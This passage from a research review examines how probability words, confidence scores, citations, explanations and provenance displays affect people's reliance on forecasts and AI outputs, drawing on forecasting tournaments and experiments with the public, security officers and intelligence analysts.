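Friedman and Baker's team used an IARPA-sponsored forecasting tournament to measure how much accuracy is lost when words replace numbers. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The team divided the probability scale into bands, rounded each forecast to the middle of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal bands for low, moderate and high, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score, so higher figures mean a greater loss of accuracy.

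| Forecasters | Seven ICD 203 terms | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| "Superforecasters" (the top 2%) | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

For most forecasters, rounding to the seven official terms reduced accuracy very little, while rounding to three bands reduced it much more. The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because they are percentages of very small scores. If someone forecasts 98% and the event happens, rounding to 83.3% makes the Brier score about 70 times worse, although both forecasts were good. The superforecasters' median loss with three bands was 55%, which is still large.

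These figures may understate the loss in practice, because they assume that every reader converts "high" back to exactly 83.3%, which Wintle's experiment shows is unrealistic. However, the tournament covered only future events, on average 76 days ahead, while the question about Tarvik and Osmere concerns the present. Friedman and colleagues expect precision to be at least as useful for questions about the present, but had no data to test this.

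Education and skill with numbers did not predict which forecasters lost the most accuracy when their forecasts were rounded. Forecasters with an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, could make finer distinctions than the others. These results weaken the argument that only mathematically minded analysts should use percentages.

### What "confidence" adds to a probability

Low, moderate and high are also the usual levels of analytic confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), argue that a confidence level combines answers to three questions: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable analysts could disagree about the probability, and how far new information could shift it.

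To test whether the answers affect decisions, they gave three scenarios to 223 national security professionals, mostly military officers, at the US National War College. In one, analysts estimated a 60% or 75% chance that rebels were holding hostages in a certain compound. The text also said whether there was little or much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their estimate. These details varied at random.

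The probability, the amount of disagreement and the scope for new information all affected support for a raid or other action. The effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed statistical significance, though reliability did affect how hard participants thought it would be to defend the decision in public. When new information could change the estimate, participants wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. When it could not, their average support for waiting was 5.0 out of 7 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if the analysts largely agreed.

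Friedman and Zeckhauser then asked 1,000 people recruited online to make political forecasts and rate their confidence in each of the three ways. Participants gave the same rating on all three scales only 17% of the time, so even people without training can tell these aspects apart. But both experiments stated the questions explicitly, so they don't show that anyone could infer the answers from the single word "high".

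Without such help, people tend to mix confidence up with probability. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) found that experts and non-experts interpreted confidence and probability as related. For the two companies, an analyst might take "high confidence" to mean that a match is very likely, that the records are good, or that the result will not change next week. If the bank is about to send ownership records, the third meaning may matter most for the analyst's next step.

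### The case for words

The usual objection to numbers is that they imply false precision, which is also PHIA's concern. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from a leading intelligence textbook about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The tournament suggests that forecasters can often make such distinctions, but not necessarily that every official can. *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgments by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident, though two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Using words would not prevent overconfidence, since an overconfident official can write "almost certain" as easily as 97%, but numbers make the error measurable. *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities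 for the Reporting of Intelligence* (Brown and Shuford, 1973) listed this among the advantages of numbers.

A better argument for words is that decision-makers need to know what a judgment means. *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* recommends giving them the essential conclusion alongside the precise details. But words can also imply a recommendation that the writer didn't intend. In the experiments reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the opposite. Analysts who are supposed to inform decisions without making them therefore have reason to be careful with probability words.

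Some decision-makers want probabilities stated as numbers. During the search for Osama bin Laden, President Obama wanted his advisers to quantify the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put it at 95% and the agency's deputy director at 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, the deputy director said the mistakes over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. By comparing the numbers, Obama learned of a disagreement about method that he could then weigh.

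Many analysts would accept probability words and numbers together. When asked about a possible single scale, 18 of Samet's captains wanted both, 11 wanted only numbers and 8 wanted only words. Between 2004 and 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit printed figures such as "1/10" beside its probability terms. According to Wintle and colleagues, the unit's members resisted at first but got used to the figures, which drew more attention to the judgments.

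### Turning a machine's score into "high", "medium" or "low"

The false-precision argument is weaker for software, which has already calculated a number. Whether the number deserves to be on the screen depends on its calibration. Suppose that links with a score of s are correct a proportion p of the time. Their expected Brier score is:

p(1 − p) + (p − s)²

If links scored 98% are correct 98% of the time, the result is 0.020. Replacing 98% with "high", read as 83.3%, raises it to 0.041, about twice as bad. But if only 85% of those links are correct, the original score gives 0.144 and "high" gives 0.128. The coarse grade does better because it hides some of the overconfidence. In the tournament, rounding to seven equal bands likewise slightly improved the typical result for ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates. Recalibrating the software would be better still, because it would also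 preserve the differences between links.

If the three bands are equal, "medium" covers 33% to 67%, so an analyst can't tell from it whether the two firms are more likely to be the same or different. "Low" could mean that they are probably different, or that the system has too little evidence to judge.

A display can avoid much of this by printing the probability, or at least its range, next to the grade, so readers don't have to click or hover to find it. It should describe the evidence separately. For Tarvik and Osmere, the display might read, "Same firm: high (98%). Evidence: three matching fields, origins unchecked. Ownership records could change this result."

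## Experiments with the general public

A reader who correctly takes "high (98%)" to mean 98% still has to decide whether to accept the link, reject it or investigate further. Most experiments on that decision use members of the public, often volunteers paid a few dollars for a short online task. Participants usually know little about the questions, so their answers depend heavily on what the machine shows them.

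### Right and wrong advice

In the standard design, people judge a series of cases with advice from a machine. Some see only the machine's answer, while others also see a confidence score, a source or an explanation. The researchers include some wrong advice so that they can compare how often people accept correct and incorrect advice.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered every question and got half of them wrong. Its answers came with or without an explanation (a paragraph of supporting facts), and with or without links to three sources. The researchers prepared the text in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity to control what participants read.

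The table divides the participants' decisions into four cells. In each cell, the first figure is for a bare answer and the second is for an answer with an explanation but no sources.

| | Participant gave Theta's answer | Participant gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | Correct acceptance: 67.2% → 78.2% | Under-reliance: 32.8% → 21.8% |
| Theta was wrong | Over-reliance: 78.2% → 82.8% | Correct rejection: 21.8% → 17.2% |

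Appropriate reliance means high rates of both accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones. The explanation raised the rate of correct acceptance but lowered the rate of correct rejection. Overall agreement rose from 72.7% to 80.5%, but that increase is not evidence of success by itself, because agreement would have risen even further if participants had accepted every answer without thinking.

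Trust ratings are even weaker evidence, because participants can give them without making a decision. A higher rating is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

People accepted bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer was often the more plausible one. The experiment is therefore a hard test of whether a display can correct a mistaken hunch, but everyday questions may be easier.

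### Confidence scores

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts in the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status. They made their own prediction for each of 40 cases, then chose between it and the machine's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two for each wrong one. Half also saw a confidence score showing how many times out of ten the machine was right about similar people, and these scores were well calibrated.

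With confidence scores, people switched to the machine's prediction more often when the score was above 80%, as intended. Without the scores, they switched about equally often whether or not the prediction was likely to be right. The scores had this effect even in groups that had to hand over the case without seeing the machine's prediction.

However, final answers were no more accurate. A low confidence score is a reason to overrule the machine only if the person can do better, and these participants generally couldn't. On their own they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the machine, and they were less accurate than the machine at every confidence level. The cases that were hard for the machine were also hard for people. The average participant would have done best by accepting every prediction and ignoring the scores.

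Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them that their version of the machine did not use marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. This made no significant difference to how often these participants switched. The advantage was small, since the machine's accuracy on ordinary test cases was 83% without that fact and 84% with it.

A language model's answer often comes without a confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. In the first of two main experiments, 122 people read answers and explanations from one of three models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal scores, calculated from token probabilities, ranked a right answer above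 a wrong one about 75–78% of the time. The readers' estimates did so only 59–60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" and more confident in one that began "I am sure", as they should be. But longer explanations also made them more confident, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

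Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal score. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This improvement is simulated, because no participant used a system that chose its wording this way. As in the census experiment, people's own answers did not improve. When participants rejected the model's answer on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

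### Scores that do not match the answer

Both experiments used informative internal scores. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercial language models state too much confidence on average, so an analyst will sometimes see a high score beside a wrong answer.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most screenshots showed high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble or a phrase in the answer. The researchers paired each confidence level with both right and wrong answers. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

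On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. This small difference was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones. Even when warned of low confidence, the average reader still thought the answer was fairly accurate. Readers could also hardly tell right answers from wrong ones on their own, rating them 3.77 and 3.62 on average.

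Warren and colleagues report no significant difference in trust between any of the displays and a bare answer. Percentages led to less trust than labels, but this gives little indication of which is better because the comparison pools right and wrong answers. When participants learned whether their answer had been correct, trust fell by 1.4 points on average if it was wrong and rose by less than half a point if it was right. Across all answers, people who had seen high confidence lost slightly more trust than people who had seen low confidence. Each participant saw only one answer, so none could learn over time whether the scores were reliable.

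Part of the problem may be that people don't agree on what the number means. The same researchers interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several changed their minds during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to. An analyst who read the 98% beside Tarvik and Osmere that way would skip the checks that the score was supposed to guide.

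Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages in a system's answers reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Whether highlighting helps overall depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Citations that nobody opens

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. A search engine found the citations after the model had written its answer. Some participants instead saw citations from other people's questions.

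Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Only the first citation made a significant difference, so these readers seem to have responded mainly to the presence of a citation.

The paper's summary also reports that even random citations increased trust, but the detailed results support this less well. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random, leaving about 0.13. The only direct comparison between random citations and none covers answers whose citations people had checked, and it shows no significant difference. The analysis also treats roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten, so the results look more certain than they are.

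People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Even this overstates how carefully people checked, because holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check, even if they never opened the page. More people checked at least once when there were five citations (59 of 101) than when there was one (24 of 96).

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that people monitor what they distrust, but it could also mean that checking made people more doubtful. The experiment did not record whether the chatbot's answers were right, so these ratings cannot be placed in the four cells.

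These habits are less careful than the ones people report. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. The findings are compatible, since a person who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time. But if a system relies on its users to catch errors, how often they check matters more than whether they ever do.

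### Sources that people can use

The experiment with Theta did record right and wrong answers, and it gives the best evidence in favour of sources. The table shows all four displays. Overall agreement is the average of the first two columns, because Theta was right half the time.

| Display | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall agreement | Participants' answers that were correct |
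|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 51.5% |

Sources alone produced the lowest agreement and the highest accuracy. The explanation alone produced the highest agreement but lower accuracy than either display with sources, so agreement would have been a poor basis for choosing a display.

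The benefit came with longer response times. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people with sources spent 1.39 minutes on the question, compared with 0.89 minutes for those without. Forty-five participants said they had gone against Theta when it conflicted with its own sources. Another 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no sources, which is a poor rule when a correct answer comes without any.

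Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one for each of the four answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They still gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

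An earlier study from IBM suggests one reason people may benefit little from a source. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a large technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films that was about half wrong, next to a correct paragraph from Wikipedia. Participants first rated the plain text. They then rated versions with factuality scores, which used numbers or colours from red to green to show how well each word or phrase agreed with the paragraph. Finally, they rated two versions with source attribution, one with numbered references and one with highlighted passages in the paragraph.

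| Display | Trust in the system (1–7) | Ease of checking the answer (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Factuality scores (six versions) | 3.21–3.62 | 4.32–4.88 |
| Numbered references | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Highlighted source passages | 3.23 | 3.81 |

Source attribution made people trust the system more but find the answer harder to check. Some participants found the markings overwhelming or distracting. Three of the six designs for factuality scores made checking significantly easier, and all three used colours instead of numbers.

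The rise in trust for a half-wrong answer was reasonable, because the factuality scores correctly marked the errors and a system that flags its mistakes deserves more trust than one that hides them. The increase came from the 87 people who had rated the plain answer's accuracy at 4 or lower. The other 17 had thought the answer accurate, so it was also reasonable that they trusted the system less once they saw the scores. But Do and colleagues had written the scores by hand and made them correct, and every participant rated the same text in the same broad order, with the plain version first. A program that coloured a false statement green might well have increased trust just as much.

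### Explanations that persuade

Theta's explanations helped people reject its wrong answers, but only when the reasoning was visibly bad. Three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally in three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

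Most participants still accepted the answers that contradicted themselves. A consistent explanation for a wrong answer gives readers even fewer signs of the error. Explanations also made participants less likely to have follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without sources or an explanation, 65% had a follow-up question, but only 28% did when the answer came with an explanation.

Highlighting can have a similar effect. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to mark the facts in a question that their reasoning relied on. The highlights helped people who were short of time recognise right answers, and do so faster. However, when the model was wrong, the highlights tended to convince people that it was right.

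In a small second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, a bar chart showing how much each fact had pushed the income prediction up or down. They hoped that when the model's confidence was low, the chart would show mixed evidence and make people more cautious. People who saw the chart accepted the model's predictions about as often as people who didn't, at every level of confidence. Only nine people were given the chart, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

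Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation in a study of 286 people, who answered multiple-choice questions about short texts. One kind was a table with the probability of each answer. Another was a counterfactual, which named the second most likely answer and described what would have to change for it to be chosen. For the two companies, a counterfactual might be that the software would have called them different firms if their telephone numbers had not matched. Participants thought counterfactuals explained more than probability scores did. The type of explanation made no difference to how readily they followed the advice.

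The researchers had written and tested these explanations themselves, so they were probably clearer than explanations generated by software. Participants who found the system easier to understand also trusted it more and performed better, but Silva and colleagues point out that their study does not establish which caused which.

Earlier results are also uneven. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that advice from a machine made people slightly more confident and that explanations did not increase their confidence further. Steyvers and colleagues describe mixed evidence on explanations from older image and text classifiers, including a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal's team.

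The difference may be that a bar chart or a table of probabilities describes a calculation and leaves readers to decide what it means, while a paragraph from a language model argues fluently for the answer. Kim and colleagues got equally fluent arguments for right and wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each was correct. If the software wrote a paragraph on why Tarvik and Osmere are the same firm, an analyst would learn only that such an argument can be made, which is true of many pairs of firms that share a company agent.

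### Knowledge, error rates and the cost of checking

Some of the disagreement among these experiments comes from how accurate the participants were compared with the machine. In a study by Lai and Tan that Zhang and colleagues discuss, a machine detected deception with 87% accuracy, while people working alone were 51% accurate. Showing people the machine's predictions and explanations made their answers more accurate, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. When the gap is that large, almost anything that leads people to accept the machine's answers more often will improve their accuracy. The gap in the census experiment was only ten points, so accepting more of the machine's answers had less to offer. A display can therefore seem to help in one study and have no effect in another, even if people are equally good at telling good advice from bad in both.

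The machine's error rate matters for the same reason. Theta was wrong half of the time, far more often than most systems that an agency would buy. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would have been correct 74% of the time with an explanation and sources, 72% with an explanation alone, 69% with sources alone and 63% with a bare answer. Sources alone would have dropped from first place to third. Someone who accepted every answer would have been correct 90% of the time.

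That calculation probably exaggerates, since people would learn to accept more from a better system. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. An agency might consider it much worse to put an innocent company on a sanctions list because of one wrong link than to miss several correct links, and would then prefer the display that led to the least over-reliance.

The effort required to check the evidence varied just as much. In the experiment with Theta, the evidence was one click away and usually settled the question. Participants in the IBM study had the evidence on the same screen. Participants in the screenshot experiment could not open the sources, so that experiment could test only how the appearance of sources affects readers.

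An analyst's checks can take much longer. Suppose that tracing a link to its original filings takes ten minutes and exposes four out of five wrong links. The analyst will work for about ten hours per error found if the links are right 98% of the time, and about one hour if they are right 80% of the time. It therefore makes sense to spend less effort checking links with high scores, provided that the scores are calibrated. If links with a score of 98% are in fact right only 85% of the time, an analyst who trusts the score will skip checks that would have found an error about every 80 minutes.

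### Applying the results to analysts

The most obvious difference between analysts and these volunteers is what they know. An analyst may have bank records or an intercepted message that the software never processed, and can then replace a doubtful answer with a better one, which participants in the census experiment could not do. Zhang and colleagues expect scores to be more useful in such cases but did not test this. Expertise may not help people judge the software's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at estimating a language model's accuracy on it, though they rated their own knowledge and few were specialists.

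Higher stakes might make analysts more careful without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the screenshot experiment, people were more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others, whether or not the answers were right. An analyst who became equally suspicious of every link would accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

Another difference is that participants in the census experiment learned after every case whether they and the machine had been right, which gave them a chance to work out when to rely on it. An analyst may never find out whether Tarvik and Osmere were the same firm. The experiments were also short, most of them less than half an hour, so they cannot show how people behave after months with a system that is nearly always right.

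The largest difference may be in how reliable the sources are. The links under Theta's answers led to mostly accurate pages, so anyone who read them carefully had a good chance of finding the truth. An analyst checking Tarvik and Osmere may not have that chance, because the records could be misleading. None of these experiments tested whether people would notice when sources that agree with the machine are wrong, or when they all come from the same original source.

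## Experiments with analysts and security specialists

Few experiments on automated outputs include working intelligence analysts. In three studies published between 2022 and 2024, a total of 39 analysts saw analytical software, six of them only in a video. Most of the other evidence comes from airport security officers, cybersecurity staff and students. Their tasks resemble an analyst's job more than trivia questions do, but the researchers rarely recorded whether participants accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones.

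### Scoring software against tradecraft standards

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) applies the nine tradecraft standards of ICD 203 to AI systems. Government and industry specialists devised it in 2019 in an exchange programme sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). An assessor rates a system on each standard from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021, *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*). The last column of the table gives invented examples of what might raise the rating of the link between Tarvik and Osmere.

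| Standard | What the assessor considers | What might raise the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Does the system identify its sources and methods? | Listing the three records and the matching method |
| Uncertainty | Does it show and explain its uncertainty? | Explaining what the 98% means |
| Distinguishing | Does it separate results from underlying data? | Marking "same firm" as an inference |
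| Alternatives | Does it assess other plausible results? | Mentioning a shared company agent |
| Customer relevance | Does it give users information they need? | Showing what the link means for sanctions |
| Logic | Does it help users see how it got the result? | Showing the weight of each field |
| Change | Does it compare the result with earlier ones? | Giving last month's score |
| Accuracy | Are its judgments as accurate as the information allows? | Getting more links right |
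| Visualization | Does it use clear visuals where they help? | Charting the weights |

A program that summarises reports could score 2 ("good") on distinguishing if it links each summary to its source reports and comes with documentation of its data and model. It would score poorly on alternatives if it offered only one set of topics even when the data were sparse or noisy.

A system can score well on most of the standards by giving its users information, so it could get a high total even if its outputs were often wrong. The sourcing question in the table is also easier to satisfy than the ICD 203 rule it comes from. The rule requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, while the question is only about identifying them. A display could score well on the question by listing all three matching records, even if a program had copied Osmere's telephone number from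 Tarvik's file.

### Matching faces at an airport

In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2024), Salehi, Ba and colleagues tested the MAST scorecard with 177 specialists, 169 of whom provided usable results. They built two systems, each in a full version designed to score well on MAST and a basic version with only what the task required. Each participant used one version and then rated it from 1 to 4 on every standard, for a total between 9 and 36.

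The first system, Facewise, helped airport security officers decide whether the photo on an identity document matched one supposedly taken at the checkpoint. The researchers recruited 152 officers at three US airports and excluded six for very slow or very inaccurate answers, leaving 73 for each version. Officers judged each pair themselves, saw the software's answer and then made a final decision.

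The basic version showed only whether the faces matched. The full version added a confidence score, warnings when the score was low, checks for expired or altered documents, and a page of details about the result and the training data. To calculate the score, the software measured the mathematical distance between two faces, compared it with a fixed threshold, and used a bell curve to convert the difference to a percentage. Such a score is calibrated only if the software's errors follow that curve.

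The software made many errors. It was right about 95% of the time on test images during its development, but about 56% of the time on a harder set. At least 40 of the experiment's 80 pairs were hard. Officers knew the software could be wrong, but not how often.

### Finding a plot in the news

The second system, READIT, sorted news articles into topics and summarised them. Its users were intelligence analysts from DHS, over half of them with at least six years' experience. Eleven used the full version and 12 used the basic one. They had about an hour to find a terrorist threat to the fictional city of Vastopolis and write a 250-word report naming the type of attack and the group behind it. The articles included several false trails.

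Both versions showed summaries, a timeline and a grid of related topics. In the full version, analysts could also open the original articles, see numbers for how closely topics were related, and read about the system's data and methods. Two researchers graded each report from 1 to 5 by how much of it concerned the real plot and how much followed false trails. They agreed on about 74% of the grades and used the lower grade when they disagreed.

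The table gives the average results for both systems. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference between the full and basic versions.

| Measure | Faces: full | Faces: basic | News: full | News: basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9–36) | 26.5 † | 21.0 | 27.8 † | 19.9 |
| General trust (1–7) | 4.62 † | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Trust in performance, process and purpose (1–7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
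| Perceived risk (1–5) | 2.67 † | 3.10 | 2.55 † | 3.33 |
| Credibility of results (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.23 | 5.39 † | 4.44 |
| Average response time (seconds) | 13.3 † | 11.3 | 274 | 214 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

### Why trust and performance need separate readings

Officers who used the full version of Facewise reported more trust in it on one of the two questionnaires and took longer over each decision, but were not significantly more accurate. Calculated from the averages and spreads, the plausible effect of the full version on accuracy ranges from a loss of half a percentage point to a gain of about 4.5 points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

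The READIT experiment was too small to support even that conclusion. Analysts with the full version wrote slightly worse reports on average, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about two points worse to one point better on a five-point scale. Some analysts may also have misread the full version's bubble chart. In pilot tests, non-experts thought bigger bubbles meant more important topics, but bubble size showed only how often a topic appeared.

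The accuracy ratings show most clearly how a display can affect opinions without improving results. Both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm, but officers rated the full version's accuracy 2.82 out of 4 and the basic version's 2.42, a significant difference. The full version's confidence scores and test results apparently made the software seem more accurate. An agency that used this rating to choose between products could pay for one that has better documentation but makes the same errors.

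MAST totals rose with trust in both experiments, which Salehi and colleagues take as evidence that the scorecard captures something relevant to trust. But participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so someone who liked the software may have rated it higher on everything. The researchers combined trust, benefit, credibility and risk into one overall measure of opinion. This measure accounted for 41% of the variation in MAST totals among officers and 74% among analysts, so the scorecard may largely have measured how much people liked the system.

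The study's design also made it likely that the two versions would receive different MAST ratings. The researchers used MAST to create the versions and then asked participants to rate them on MAST, with the relevant features described beside each question. On the uncertainty question, officers with the full version read that it displayed a certainty score, while the others read that theirs did not. Salehi and colleagues point out that the participants had no part in designing the software or the scorecard. But two of the researchers, Erik Blasch and James Sung, had helped to create MAST, so an independent test would still be useful.

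People can come to trust a system without using it. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the READIT team's account of its design process, describes a trial in which 43 people recruited online watched a demonstration of an earlier design. Those who saw the full version trusted it more, though they could not check whether its summaries were right.

These ratings do not measure whether people trusted the software at the right times. If Facewise was right on 95% of 40 easy pairs and 56% of 40 hard ones, it would have been right about 76% of the time on its own, almost the same as the officers who used it. The officers may have corrected some of its errors and added as many of their own, or accepted most of its answers. Salehi and colleagues think it may be possible to compare trust with accuracy for Facewise, but their published results do not include this comparison.

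### Seeing the limits of a search

*The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2023) reports an experiment with British analysts that tested a narrower kind of transparency, access to a description of what the software does. The ten analysts came from the police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service, and each had at least three years' full-time experience in work involving networks of people and things. They used Pan, a program the researchers had helped to develop, which searches a database to answer questions written in ordinary English.

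The task came from a real investigation. Someone had sent the text message "I'll buy the gun" to a phone belonging to a known criminal, and analysts had to suggest who owned the sender's phone. The evidence pointed most strongly to a man called Paul Richards, but it could not prove any answer.

All ten analysts received Pan's answers as a diagram of people, phones and organisations. Five could also read an explanation of the purpose and limits of each step of the search. These explanations mattered because similar questions triggered different searches. Asking what was "associated" with a person returned only direct links, while asking what was "connected" triggered a wider search that stopped after three steps and returned only the shortest path.

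One analyst assumed that if Pan found no path, none existed. After reading the description, the analyst noticed that "it is only looking for three" and later planned questions to find other routes. Analysts without the descriptions had to guess. One thought "connections" covered every indirect link and dismissed an important suspect as a result.

The researchers recorded what the analysts said, classified remarks that showed understanding or misunderstanding, and compared the rates per ten minutes. Analysts who could read the descriptions misunderstood the system less often (p = 0.005), understood it more often (p = 0.042), and had fewer pauses of over three minutes between questions (p = 0.009), and they finished faster. The two groups understood the facts of the case about equally well, and everyone reached a plausible answer.

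Each group had only five people, so the result could easily depend on who was in each group. The researchers made five comparisons using one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction. The results for misunderstanding and pauses would have met a threshold of p < 0.01, set to allow for the number of tests, but the result for understanding would not. There were fewer than 15 long pauses in total. Analysts who had just read about the search limits were also more likely to mention them, which would have counted as understanding.

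Even so, the mistakes are instructive because the problem was what the search had left out. The displayed links were correct, and the analysts read most of them correctly. If an analyst asks whether Tarvik and Osmere share an owner and the ownership chain has four steps, a search that stops at three will miss the connection. One sentence stating the search limit would alert the analyst to this gap, which citations for the displayed results cannot reveal.

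The experiment could not show how people use Pan in practice, because a researcher operated it for the analysts over a video call. The analysts also had less than an hour with it. With more time, those without the descriptions might have discovered the limits themselves.

### Arguments with their provenance attached

*Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) describes CISpaces, a research prototype that lets analysts see the reasoning and history behind a conclusion. An analyst draws a map of claims and links each one to others that support or contradict it. The software identifies sets of mutually consistent claims, each of which can serve as a hypothesis. It also suggests questions that might expose a weak argument, such as whether the expert behind a claim is reliable. Each item carries a provenance record in the PROV format.

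In the demonstration, people in the fictional city of Kish fall ill and a water-pumping station explodes. One hypothesis is that bacteria in the water reacted with chlorine to produce an explosive gas, and that emergency workers spread the illness by using local water. The claim about the workers comes from a crisis report, and its provenance record shows the report is a year old. Once the analyst adds the report's age as an objection, the software rejects the claim and everything that depends on it. The hypothesis could still explain the explosion, but it no longer explains the illness.

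The developers designed CISpaces with the help of analysts, then asked six others from Britain and the United States to evaluate it. The six watched a ten-minute video and answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions, but did not use the software. Most of their answers were favourable. All six thought tracking provenance was very important, provided nobody could edit the record and it stayed out of the way until needed. One observed that the same information often arrives in several forms and looks like separate reports, which is the danger of circular reporting.

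Another participant thought drawing the diagrams would "increase the time required tenfold". The six participants thought CISpaces would be more useful for training and for longer analyses by several people than for urgent work.

Toniolo and colleagues conclude that CISpaces could improve performance, but their evaluation measured opinions of a demonstration. A statistical model of what might lead analysts to adopt the software also gave some odd results. In the model, for example, analysts found CISpaces less useful the more they thought it improved the quality of their analysis. The developers attribute such contradictions to the small sample. The opinions are still useful for deciding what to build next, and giving analysts a case and a deadline could test the complaint about time.

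### Taking over another analyst's work

Provenance records could also help an analyst who takes over an unfinished case. Block, Esmaeili and colleagues (2022) tested two kinds of summary in *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies in a Collaborative Hand-off*. The scenario came from intelligence work, but the participants were 41 undergraduates on a computer science course, of whom 36 provided usable results. On average, they rated their ability to analyse data at about 3 out of 10.

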